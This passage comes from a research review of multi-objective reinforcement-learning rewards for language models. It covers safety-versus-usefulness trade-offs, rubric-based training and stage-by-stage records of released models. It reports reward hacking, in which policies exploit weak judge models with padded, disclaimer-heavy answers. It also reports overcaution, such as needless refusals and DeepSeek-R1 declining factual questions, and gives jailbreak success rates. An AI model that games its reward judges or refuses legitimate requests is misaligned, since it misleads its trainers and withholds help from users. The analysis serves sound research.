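Loye and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time. Without the helpfulness dimension, Qwen3-8B became slightly safer, but its tool use fell by another 2.1 points. Without the dimension for tool inputs, its safety score rose by 6.2 points and tool use fell by 3.8. So even here, gains in safety came with losses in usefulness, and the weights determined the balance between them. Only 118 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmless, and a larger share might have protected tool use better.

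### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in ways that matter more than their headline results:

| Study | Training | Setting | Correct answers rewarded | Test for needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond SFT* | Reinforcement learning | Chat | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Chat | No | Yes |
| Shen, Xia and colleagues | DPO | Chat and tutoring | Yes | No |
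| Xie and colleagues | SFT | Chat | No | Only with unmodified data |
| Plaut | DPO | Agents | No | Indirect, through helpfulness scores |
| Loye and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Agents | No | Indirect, through ordinary tool use |

The results for reinforcement learning look better than those for DPO, but no study compares the two fairly. The trade-off Plaut reported may come from the choice of preference pairs, and the collapse of the DPO models in the RUBAS experiments may come from their settings. Chat and agent results are also hard to compare, because refusing is often the right answer to a harmful question, while an agent with a legitimate task usually needs to check first and then act.

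The evidence on needless refusals is more consistent. They rose sharply after SFT on mostly harmful prompts, and fell when Zhang and colleagues included harmless prompts and gave no reward for refusing them. Yuan and colleagues' safety test of PAPO leaves open the same question as *Beyond SFT*.

None of the six studies in the table compared chat models trained on a correctness reward with and without a safety evaluator. That comparison would show whether the evaluator prevents the small increases in harm that Cho and colleagues measured after RLVR, and how many more harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

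## Experiments on answer quality and general ability

Training can leave refusals intact and still make ordinary answers padded, off the point or wrong in their details. Rubric training is a good test of this because a rubric is a multi-evaluator reward with many parts. In the most detailed experiment so far, rubric training made medical answers more complete, but judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the answers the model gave before training. Rewards that checked instructions or facts directly had better results, while training on reasoning alone damaged a few abilities and improved others.

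### Training on rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open questions in medicine and science. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Each prompt had its own rubric, with about 26 criteria on average in the sample they analysed. A judge model decided whether each criterion $k$ held for a response ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). With weights $w_k$, the reward was

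$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a response earns that part of the reward by avoiding it. Every weight in the training rubrics was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A fault lowered the reward only if a criterion explicitly required its absence.

Suppose a rubric for the text message warning an elderly woman about scam calls gives 4 points for mentioning bank codes, 3 for telling her to ring the bank on a number she knows, 2 for an example of what a scammer might say, and 1 for being short enough to read at a glance. A full page with the example earns 0.9 and a two-line message without it earns 0.8, so GRPO pushes the model toward the full page. These weights are invented, but real rubrics had a similar balance.

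The researchers ran the training twice in each domain, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only for evaluation. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1 per cent in both domains.

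### Exploiting the weak judge

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's score did not. On medical prompts it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. To find out what the policy was still learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is

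$$\frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of what the weak judge counted as new progress was progress that no panel member accepted. With the strong judge the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Larger policies did not solve the problem, since the rate also climbed by about 25 points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

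In 36 per cent of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, it gave full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent it credited something the response did not state, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related but different claim or a response that was merely on topic. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, served as an external check. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper describes that loss as a quarter of the earlier gain, but it is about 19 per cent when calculated from the published scores. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

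The panel serves as a reference, but its verdicts can be wrong. On medical criteria that human experts had marked as passed or failed, the strong judge scored 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. Because the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 models, so their labels don't directly test how well any judge grades the longer answers that training produced.

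### Judges with and without the rubric

A more accurate judge does not help if the rubric itself leaves out something important. To test this, the researchers had the panel compare answers from before and after the medical run with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, first on the medical test prompts and then on HealthBench:

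| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges found the same pattern on the medical prompts, but their instructions favored shorter answers. The instructions listed conciseness among the five qualities to rate and said to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness counted errors instead of measuring the share of claims that were wrong, so a longer answer could lose points even if each claim was as reliable as before. In effect, the judges "without a rubric" used a short rubric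 with different priorities. Those priorities seem sensible for medical advice, but no human readers compared the two sets of answers.

The decline was much milder on HealthBench, where judges without the rubric preferred the original on 57 per cent of prompts that had a clear winner under both kinds of judging. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the training never used those rubrics and these judges never saw them. A simpler explanation is that the answers lengthened less, becoming 1.7 times as long on HealthBench compared with 2.8 times as long on the medical test prompts.

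Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in answer quality. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with the original.

### What the rubrics rewarded

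The proposed cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that penalise faults carried 8.6 per cent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

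The changes in the model's scores followed the reward weights. The model met 27.6 per cent of the inclusion criteria before training and 42.5 per cent afterwards, while its score on the fault criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as telling readers to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. These disclaimers increased the reward, but the judges' safety rating did not improve on these prompts.

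When the researchers compared checkpoints on the same prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The correlation between the number of criteria met and the share of claims that were false was about zero. This suggests that the trained model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Even if the share of false claims stays the same, the extra ones may matter to a patient who acts on one of them. If length is the main problem, limiting it might help as much as a better fact-checker.

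These results don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Proving it would require a second run with the same judge and prompts but much more weight on faults, which the researchers did not have. They also trained only once per configuration, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. The direction is more certain, because quality fell in all four runs.

They propose a way to stop training before the judge's errors take over. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers become, per token, when they remove the rubric:

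$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)\right]$$

Here $o$ is an answer, $x$ is the prompt and $C$ is the rubric, and log-probabilities are averaged over tokens. Computing $\Delta$ requires no outside judge, and in all four runs it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But $\Delta$ measures closeness to answers that satisfy the rubric, so it cannot detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

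### Random and systematic errors

A second study seems to contradict the warning about weak judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with twelve different judges on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions. Three frontier models scored the results. On a mixed HealthBench set, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.33 before training. Training with eleven of the twelve judges raised this to between 0.34 and 0.46, and how often those judges agreed with the frontier models did not predict how the resulting scores ranked. Grok 4.20 agreed with the frontier models less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but the model trained with it scored 0.46, against 0.37 for GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, achieved on average about 95 per cent of the available improvement across the tests, at roughly 1 per cent of the frontier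 models' grading cost.

One possible explanation is that training tolerates random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability $a$ and misses a met one with probability $b$, whatever the response looks like. When all weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] = a + (1 - a - b)\,R$$

where $R$ is the reward a perfect judge would give. With both error rates at 20 per cent, the expected difference between two responses shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size, but the better response still comes out ahead on average. Random errors of this kind slow learning without misdirecting it. This fits an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, in which random errors in up to 20 per cent of the rewards for code cost about 1 point.

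The formula also shows that GPT-4o-mini's errors in the Scale AI study were not random. With random errors, the training reward could have risen only when the panel's score rose. It kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so the policy must have moved toward responses that the judge overrated.

Some systematic errors are harmless, however. If a judge wrongly credits the same criterion in every response to a prompt, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's mean. Only errors that differ between responses in a group change their ranking. Ordinary agreement scores count both kinds, which may be one reason they predicted training results so poorly.

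This distinction does not explain why the two studies differ, because Plesner and colleagues also used real judges with systematic errors. The difference in final tests explains more. Plesner and colleagues scored every trained model with rubrics, and by that standard the weak judge in the Scale AI study also did reasonably well. The model trained with that judge gained 0.063 on HealthBench, about 62 per cent of the gain with the strong judge. The Scale AI researchers found the worst decline in quality when they removed the rubric, which Plesner and colleagues did not do.

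Their answers may well have had the same fault. On the legal and financial questions, average length grew with every judge from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, and the 5,000-token limit cut off between 35 and 96 per cent of answers. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

Their title also fits the largest model best. On the mixed HealthBench set, only three of eleven judges improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the hard prompts alone, nine of the eleven did, so its scores on easier prompts must often have fallen. Training with the weakest judge, LFM2 24B, shortened that model's answers to about one token. Another judge, Qwen3 8B, agreed with the frontier models on about three-quarters of verdicts, yet every model trained with it ended far below its starting score on the mixed set. The researchers could not explain this drop.

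### VerIF

Rewarding several criteria can also preserve or improve dialogue quality. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions with several constraints. A program checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged the other constraints, such as style. Each evaluator gave a response 1 if it met all the constraints that evaluator checked and 0 otherwise, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

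They ran GRPO on about 22,000 instructions with two starting models: the SFT version of Tülu 3 and a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. All scores except MT-Bench are percentages:

| Test | Tülu 3 SFT, before | After | DeepSeek distilled, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
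| MT-Bench (chat) | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 78.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH (harder mathematics) | 11.4 | 12.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 36.4 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 67.4 | 67.9 | 21.5 | 32.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 58.3 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 75.6 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that general abilities did not suffer, and the table mostly supports them. The few losses are small, and the 1.1-point drop on AlpacaEval is well within chance. But neither model was very good at conversation to begin with. By comparison, the finished Tülu 3, which went through preference training, scored 39.9 on AlpacaEval. The results are therefore better evidence that this reward can improve a rough model than that it would preserve the quality of a good assistant. The eight tests also don't measure refusals.

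The design of the reward may explain why these models did not become worse at chat, whereas the rubric-trained models became worse at medical answers. Length was one of the constraints, so padding could reduce the reward, and meeting one more constraint earned a response extra reward only if it met all the others of that kind. No experiment has isolated the effects of these features.

Both evaluators were useful. With only the program's checks, IFEval accuracy was 74.7 per cent, and the score on CFBench, which tests a wider range of constraints, fell from 72 to 59. When the language model judged every constraint, including those a program could check, IFEval accuracy was 81.7 per cent. The training reward rose more steeply in that run than with the program's checks alone, and the researchers suspect this is because a language model is easier to fool.

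### RewardAgent

An earlier study by the same group tested a combination closer to ordinary chat training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, which adds two checks to a preference model's score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

A language model reads the prompt $x$ and selects the set $A_x$ of checks that apply. One check compares the factual claims on which two responses differ, and the other writes and runs a short program for each explicit constraint. All weights were 1.

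The researchers used these scores to choose DPO training pairs from answers written by the model being trained, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. Using the preference model alone raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.2 to 6.0, but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 54.8 to 51.6 per cent. Adding the two checks recovered this loss, bringing TriviaQA to 55.3 per cent, with MT-Bench at 6.1. IFEval accuracy was 58.2 per cent with the checks and 52.7 per cent without them.

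The advantage was smaller when the pairs came from other models' answers. The combined reward still scored higher than the preference model alone on TriviaQA (55.1 against 52.5 per cent), but lower on MT-Bench (5.8 against 6.0). The MT-Bench difference means little because the test has only 80 conversations. The experiment cannot show whether a policy would learn to exploit flaws in the checks during long reinforcement learning, because the training used DPO on fixed pairs.

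### Forgetting after narrow training

If developers reward only reasoning, abilities that the reward never measures may decline. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, tested this in models that handle images as well as text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems, then tried replay, which mixes in examples of other tasks, here locating objects and reading text in images. The table shows five of their nine benchmarks:

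| Training | LISA (outlining objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro | VizWiz (everyday photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 50.8 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 33.9 | 62.5 |
| Equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 31.9 | 54.1 |
| Equal replay with KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 53.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 62.0 |

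In a controlled run by Phan and colleagues, reasoning training lowered scores on LISA by 7.5 points and on OCRBench v2 by about 1, and raised the other seven scores. This is a narrower loss than the general one they describe. LISA may have dropped most because it tests outlining objects, which needs no chain of reasoning. Their comparisons of released reasoning models with the originals show more widespread losses, but formatting problems can look like lost ability in such comparisons. Vision-R1-7B scored exactly 0 on AI2D, a test about diagrams on which the original model scored 67.6, so the grader probably could not read its answers.

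Equal replay restored the lost LISA points but gave up part of the reasoning gain. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reasoning scores further and did nothing for LISA. The researchers' own method, RECAP, also changes the weight of each objective during training. For objective $k$, it adds a measure of recent improvement $c_k$ to a measure of instability $i_k$, and sets the weight to

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\, e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}}$$

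where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ is 5 by default. The format reward soon stops improving and becomes stable, so it loses weight relative to the accuracy reward, which keeps fluctuating.

RECAP beat equal replay on all nine benchmarks, but the reweighting seems too slight to explain this. Later in training, $c_k$ was close to 1 for most objectives, while $i_k$ was about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and near 0 for format. With $T = 5$, these values give accuracy only about 6 per cent more weight than format. Larger differences early in training may have mattered more, or RECAP may have benefited from a lucky run. The evidence for replay itself is stronger, since every version of it kept the LISA score close to or above its starting value. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, mixing pretraining text into RLHF.

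Training on other tasks also shortened the model's reasoning, which averaged 27 words per problem with RECAP, compared with 67 after training on reasoning alone.

### Fewer abstentions and confident errors

A model trained on checked answers may also stop admitting that it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, include this in what they call the "RLVR tax", along with weaker instruction following and greater exposure to jailbreaks and privacy leaks.

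They tested factual questions on three families of models. Accuracy covers only the questions that the models being compared all attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is ideal:

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy, per cent | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| Distilled 14B (SFT) | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
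| Reinforcement learning, 14B | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| Distilled 32B (SFT) | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

Every reasoning model attempted far more questions than the ordinary assistant in its family. For the Qwen models, the increase in attempts did not come with better knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning answered 10 per cent of the shared questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 78 per cent.

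But the table gives little reason to blame RLVR. SFT models show almost the same drop in abstentions, and their calibration is slightly worse than that of the matching reinforcement learning models. DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that SFT and RLHF can have similar side effects. Reasoning training in general seems to reduce abstention, while its effect on calibration depends on the model. The reward can also increase abstention. When Bottman and Oblomkov heavily penalized wrong answers, their model declined most problems.

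Other studies provide mixed evidence on whether reasoning training weakens instruction following. Some found that models trained for long reasoning ignored formats and constraints more often, particularly in long answers, while another found that RLVR improved precise instruction following. Tu and colleagues recommend rewarding instruction following or correct format, or at least testing them separately. VerIF's results support the first option, since the distilled reasoning model gained almost 16 points on IFEval.

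They also warn that reports can overstate the gains in reasoning. Open-RS3-1.5B had a published score of 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024, but averaged 30.9 per cent when they sampled 32 answers to each problem under standard settings. Some test problems may also have been in the training data. Given only the first 80 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right final answer 58 per cent of the time, but it never did so on the newer AIME 2025. Many experiments on side effects, including those of Cho and colleagues, measure reasoning by testing Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, so the gains being compared with any loss of safety or quality may come partly from recall.

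## Records of released models, stage by stage

Most of the experiments so far used small or medium-sized models and rewards with only a few parts. Companies train larger models on broader mixtures, and some publish test scores after each stage of training. These records come from realistic conditions, but they are observational. A new stage usually changes the prompts, the rewards and the permitted response length at once, and there is no parallel run without that stage for comparison. Developers also choose which checkpoint to release and which tests to report. If a chat score holds steady from stage to stage, that may be partly because they discarded the checkpoints where it fell.

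### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating SFT with reinforcement learning, and used its broadest mixture of rewards in the final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in this stage, rules scored mathematics, code and logic problems, while two reward models scored general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. A response could therefore lose reward for planning the bank-code scam in its reasoning, even if the final answer declined to write the message.

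The stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training on a preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, training on the helpfulness reward made the model worse at competitive programming, a reasoning task, even as the reward kept rising.

Over the whole stage, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by about 25 points, while mathematics and code improved slightly. DeepSeek rated the finished model's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when an external filter was added. The clearest weakness was on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. R1 got 63.7 per cent right, less than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, mainly because it refused some questions after safety training. DeepSeek estimated that it would have scored over 70 per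 cent without that training.

### Nemotron-Cascade: preferences first

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead started with preferences, training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one kind of reward at a time. RLHF followed SFT, and the later stages covered instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, in that order. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the later stages close to the chat behaviour that RLHF had produced.

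The table follows two of their three models. Chat is the score on Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers to difficult user prompts with those of a baseline model. All figures are percentages:

| After this stage | Chat, 8B | IFEval, 8B | AIME 2025, 8B | Chat, 14B | IFEval, 14B | AIME 2025, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 69.8 | 81.1 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 93.1 | 56.2 | 81.8 |
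| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 89.3 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 81.8 | 83.5 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 89.5 | 81.9 | 83.3 |

RLHF greatly improved chat. It also raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, by 9 to 11 points, although its prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming. Wang and colleagues think programming improved because RLHF made the reasoning shorter and less repetitive, so it was more likely to finish within the token limit. They excluded mathematics prompts from the RLHF data because a reward model scores mathematics less reliably than an answer checker does. In early experiments, including those prompts lowered AIME 2025 performance by 2 per cent.

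Chat scores fell after RLHF, mostly during the instruction-following stage. The three later stages together lowered scores by 0.5 points for the 8B model, 0.7 for the 14B model, and 0.1 for a third model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. Mathematics training alone lowered all three scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points, and programming training then restored part of the loss. The researchers attribute most differences of this size to noise in the tests and the choice of checkpoint, which is plausible. However, many Arena-Hard prompts concern programming, so better code could hide a small decline in ordinary conversation.

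The sharpest conflict was between human preferences and strict instructions. RLHF lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points across the three models. An answer that people like may still break a rule about length or format. Rewarding only the rules had the opposite problem, because a badly written summary could earn full marks as long as it stayed under 300 words. For the two models in the table, the researchers therefore used a gated reward:

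$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{R}_i) & \text{if response } i \text{ meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{R}_i$ is the preference model's score, normalized within the group, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Responses that meet the constraints score between 1 and 2, so the preference model ranks only those responses. Even with this gate, chat scores fell by about 3 points.

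In mathematics training, the researchers scored a response that mixed languages −1, below the 0 for a wrong answer. The same penalty made the model worse at programming. When no program in a group passed its tests, training reinforced wrong programs written in one language because they scored above wrong ones that mixed languages. The researchers changed the penalty to 0 for programming, which removed this incentive.

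The stage tables give no safety scores for the models, although harmlessness was one of the aims of the RLHF data. NVIDIA's RewardBench safety score of 93.9 per cent is for its reward model, not the trained assistants. These results are therefore good evidence that training on mathematics and code can leave a chat score almost unchanged, but they provide no evidence about refusals.

### Rufus-Air: preferences last

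In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon trained the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages. They put RLHF last because a preference reward is easy to exploit, and a late stage gives the model less time to learn to exploit it. They do not claim that this order protects earlier gains, since every stage updates the same weights.

The researchers usually tested a checkpoint only on the skills that the stage before or after it targeted. This leaves many gaps, marked here with dashes. The Arena-Hard columns use version 2 of the test, so they are not comparable with NVIDIA's scores:

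| After this stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 90.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Reasoning | 88.0 | 68.6 | – | – | – |
| Programming | – | 75.9 | 90.5 | – | – |
| Instruction following | – | – | 94.5 | – | – |
| General tool use | – | – | – | – | – |
| Coding agent | – | – | – | – | – |
| Search agent | – | – | – | 83.1 | 38.6 |
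| RLHF | 88.3 | 76.4 | 95.4 | 89.1 | 53.0 |

The first chat scores come after the seventh stage, when the model won 38.6 per cent of creative-writing comparisons. GLM-4.5-Air, the official assistant built from the same base, won 60.3 per cent. Six rounds of reinforcement learning may have damaged the model's writing, or it may already have written poorly after SFT. A creative-writing score from the SFT checkpoint would help show which explanation is right.

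RLHF raised the creative-writing score by 14.4 points and the hard-prompt score by 6. The final mathematics and programming scores are slightly higher than the last ones measured before RLHF, but several training stages separate those measurements from RLHF. Those stages could have raised the scores and RLHF could then have lowered them. On Seal-0, a test of search agents that the researchers ran immediately before and after RLHF, the score fell from 54.0 to 51.4 per cent.

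Neither the stage table nor the main comparison with other models includes a safety test. The results also don't show whether RLHF works better first or last. Chang and colleagues' base model, data and version of the chat test all differed from NVIDIA's, and any of these differences could matter more than the order.

### MAI-Thinking-1: specialists and a safety gate

Microsoft trained different skills separately before combining them in one model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes three specialist models built from the same base model, which has about a trillion parameters. Microsoft trained one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, another for agentic coding and tool use, and the third for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' responses through supervised fine-tuning, and applied a light round of reinforcement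 learning to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals.

Helpfulness and safety made up 33 per cent of the SFT examples but only 2 per cent of the tokens, because reasoning responses are so long. Microsoft AI reports that this imbalance did not harm helpfulness or safety. In the final stage, however, performance on complex problems declined slowly unless the developers kept some science and programming problems in the mixture and allowed long responses. This resembles the safety tax, but the final stage also trained style, so safety may not have been the only cause.

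In the announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company says it treated unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as "defects in the same reward construction". The technical report explains the rule in words. Written as a formula, it is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\min} & \text{if } y \text{ violates the safety policy} \\ \sum_k w_k r_k(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

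where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The weighted sum includes a preference model's score and, for some prompts, further judges. Safety judges check whether a response violates the policy, whether it refuses or helps as much as it should, and whether its tone is right. Only a policy violation triggers the minimum reward.

Training therefore penalizes the two defects differently. A text message that tricks an elderly woman into revealing her bank codes gets the minimum reward, however well the model writes it. A refusal to write a message warning her about such scams doesn't violate the safety policy, so it only loses points within the weighted sum. This fits the company's stated aim of weighing defects by potential harm, but the weights then determine how strongly training discourages needless refusals.

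In an audit of responses from training, 87.8 per cent of those that violated the safety policy received at least 3 out of 5 from the preference model. An ordinary weighted sum was therefore not enough, because without the gate many of these responses could have received a positive reward for being well written.

For other goals, such as instruction following, Microsoft used a lexicographic rule, in which secondary rewards count only if all the responses in a group tie on the primary one. If the primary reward were a yes-or-no safety score, eight unsafe drafts would tie and the rule would favour the most helpful of them, an outcome the gate prevents.

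Microsoft AI compared the finished MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories of harm. It measured safety on high-risk requests and helpfulness on low-risk ones, and published the results as a scatter plot without numbers for each category. MAI-Thinking-1 was ahead on at least one of the two measures in five categories. The largest gains were in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, self-harm, and elections and politics. The other categories were hate, cyber harm, illegal content, sexual content and regulated goods. Being ahead on one measure is a weak standard, because a model can meet it just by refusing more requests of every kind.

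Simple jailbreak attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and 5.7 per cent against Sonnet 4.6. Attacks that combined several techniques succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and 15.0 per cent against Sonnet. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and 26.4 per cent against Sonnet. The scores of the other companies' models reflect the effect of their providers' safety filters.

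Human raters also compared the models on 1,276 everyday tasks. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 by 49 per cent to 45, and Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52 per cent to 43. They found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise than either. The model also scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025, so strong mathematical reasoning is compatible with good conversation. But comparisons with other companies' models can't show whether training on one skill reduced another.

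Microsoft found a trade-off during development. For each release, it plotted safety against needless refusals and general quality across training recipes, and looked for the point where further safety gains led to too many needless refusals or too large a drop in quality. Every release candidate had to pass thresholds based on this analysis. The published safety results therefore partly reflect selection, because Microsoft used its internal evaluation set to decide which models could advance.

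### Olmo 3: better reasoning, worse chat

The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few published records with both chat and safety scores at every stage. The researchers trained their reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. An answer checker scored mathematics, test programs scored code, rules scored instruction following, and a judge model scored chat. The researchers list no separate safety data for reinforcement learning, although some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT collection, which includes safety prompts.

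They trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 750 steps, released it, and then continued to 2,300 steps for a second release. All scores are percentages, and PopQA is a test of factual recall:

| Model and stage | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | PopQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, SFT | 66.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 33.1 | 64.8 |
| 32B, DPO | 70.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| 32B, 750 steps | 72.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 68.8 |
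| 32B, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 93.8 | 69.1 | 30.9 | 83.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 57.6 | 77.9 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 65.8 |
| 7B, DPO | 62.7 | 75.9 | 50.6 | 24.7 | 67.7 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.6 | 88.2 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 70.7 |

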